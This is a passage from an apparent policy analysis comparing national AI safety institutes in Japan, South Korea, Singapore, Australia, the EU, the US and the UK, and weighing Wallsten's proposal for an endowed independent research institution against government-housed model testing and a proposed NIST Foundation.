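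The comparison between J-AISI and the South Korean institute will become more useful in 2027. By Lee's figures, J-AISI had about nine times as much money in 2026, and both institutes were still in their original hosts. If J-AISI builds its test facility and starts evaluating frontier models while the Korean team stays at six people, money will be the most likely reason for the difference.

### Singapore and Australia

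Singapore and Australia belong to the International Network but are not among the eight cases, so we can use them to check whether the same patterns hold elsewhere. In May 2024 Singapore gave the role of safety institute to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which had opened in June 2022. Singapore therefore had an institute at once, with specialists who already worked on testing and standards. J-AISI's slides mention the Singapore institute's safety testing tools for language models, which are meant to support international standards. So far Singapore fits the pattern of the other hosts.

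Singapore's early testing is more surprising. The Centre for Future Generations credited Singapore in 2024 with red-teaming a frontier model, when J-AISI was writing its first guides. A host that already did this kind of work seems to have helped more than one that provided only offices and a payroll.

Money may explain part of it. The Digital Trust Centre began with a grant worth about US$37 million, more than the $30 million that Congress gave the US centre over its first three fiscal years. How much of the grant remained by 2024 is unknown. There is also no equivalent count of Singapore's testers, so its rate of growth can't be compared with Japan's.

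Funding does not explain all the differences between the cases. The EU AI Office started with €46.5 million, several times the US centre's yearly allocation, but took longer to appoint the leaders of its safety work. Its duty to enforce the AI Act is a more convincing explanation for the delay than its budget.

Australia provides much less evidence. It signed the plan for the Network in Seoul in May 2024 and became a founding member that November, but J-AISI's slides date the Australian institute to November 2025, 18 months after Seoul and a year after Australia joined the Network. The slides give no staff or budget figures, and the date may mark an announcement rather than the start of work.

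### Bodies outside government

Some people doubt that governments should house this work at all. Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in March 2026 that institutes inside government are politically fragile, citing the American and British renamings as his main evidence. He also thinks that institutions drift towards whatever is easy to measure, and that national institutes test models partly because testing produces results they can report.

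Wallsten proposes a small independent research institution with 14 resident scholars and a budget of about $12 million a year. AI companies and foundations would fund it through a $250 million endowment that they could not withdraw. The endowment would have to yield a little under 5 per cent a year to cover the costs indefinitely. Donors would have no board seats and no veto. He compares the institution to the RAND Corporation, whose researchers developed much of the theory of nuclear deterrence, and to the Santa Fe Institute, an independent centre for the study of complex systems.

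He does not favour universities either. His example is Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied long-term risks to humanity and closed in April 2024. It had money from outside donors, but the faculty it belonged to froze its fundraising in 2020 and later declined to renew contracts. A university can close a centre for reasons unrelated to AI policy, which is relevant to Singapore, whose institute is in a university, and to Canada, where universities employ most of the researchers the institute funds.

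One objection to relying on outside evaluators is that they lack access and authority. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's and OpenAI's chief executives were promoting independent evaluators, but that the companies could limit those evaluators' access and stop using them. IFP argues that government needs its own expert team because much knowledge about frontier models stays secret inside companies. Some questions also require classified information. An outside group could hardly find out whether AI systems on the government's secret networks have hidden weaknesses, or compare its tests of a foreign model with intelligence reports.

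This reply works against proposals to replace the institutes with private evaluators, but it mostly doesn't apply to Wallsten's. His scholars would study companies, governments and their incentives, so they would not need unreleased models. He leaves model testing to safety institutes and companies. For $12 million, more than Congress gives the US centre in a year, a government would get research on which rules work but no model testing.

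Wallsten also overstates how fragile government institutes are. He writes that the British institute suffered a similar fate to the American one, yet in his own inventory of institutions he cites it as proof that a government can build serious technical capacity. His warning fits the US centre better. Its staff kept testing models, but the administration could order them to stop publishing the results. Nobody could have given that order to an institution with its own endowment. But the centre could test models that developers had not released, and an endowed institution would have had no means of demanding access to them.

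Most of the eight institutes cannot compel a developer to do anything, so authority is a weaker argument for placing them in government than it first appears. The UK institute depends on consent, as a private evaluator does, but the government can negotiate for it. British ministers did so in October 2026, when American pressure threatened its early access.

A middle course would keep the testers in government and let outside money help them. The EPIC Act, a bill, would create a NIST Foundation, a non-profit that could accept money from companies and philanthropists for fellowships and joint projects. Congress would still pay for the US centre's core work. IFP supports the bill because a foundation could spend more flexibly than a federal agency. But the foundation would lack the protection Wallsten wants from an endowment, because developers could give money year by year to support the centre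 that tests their models and stop if they disliked the results.
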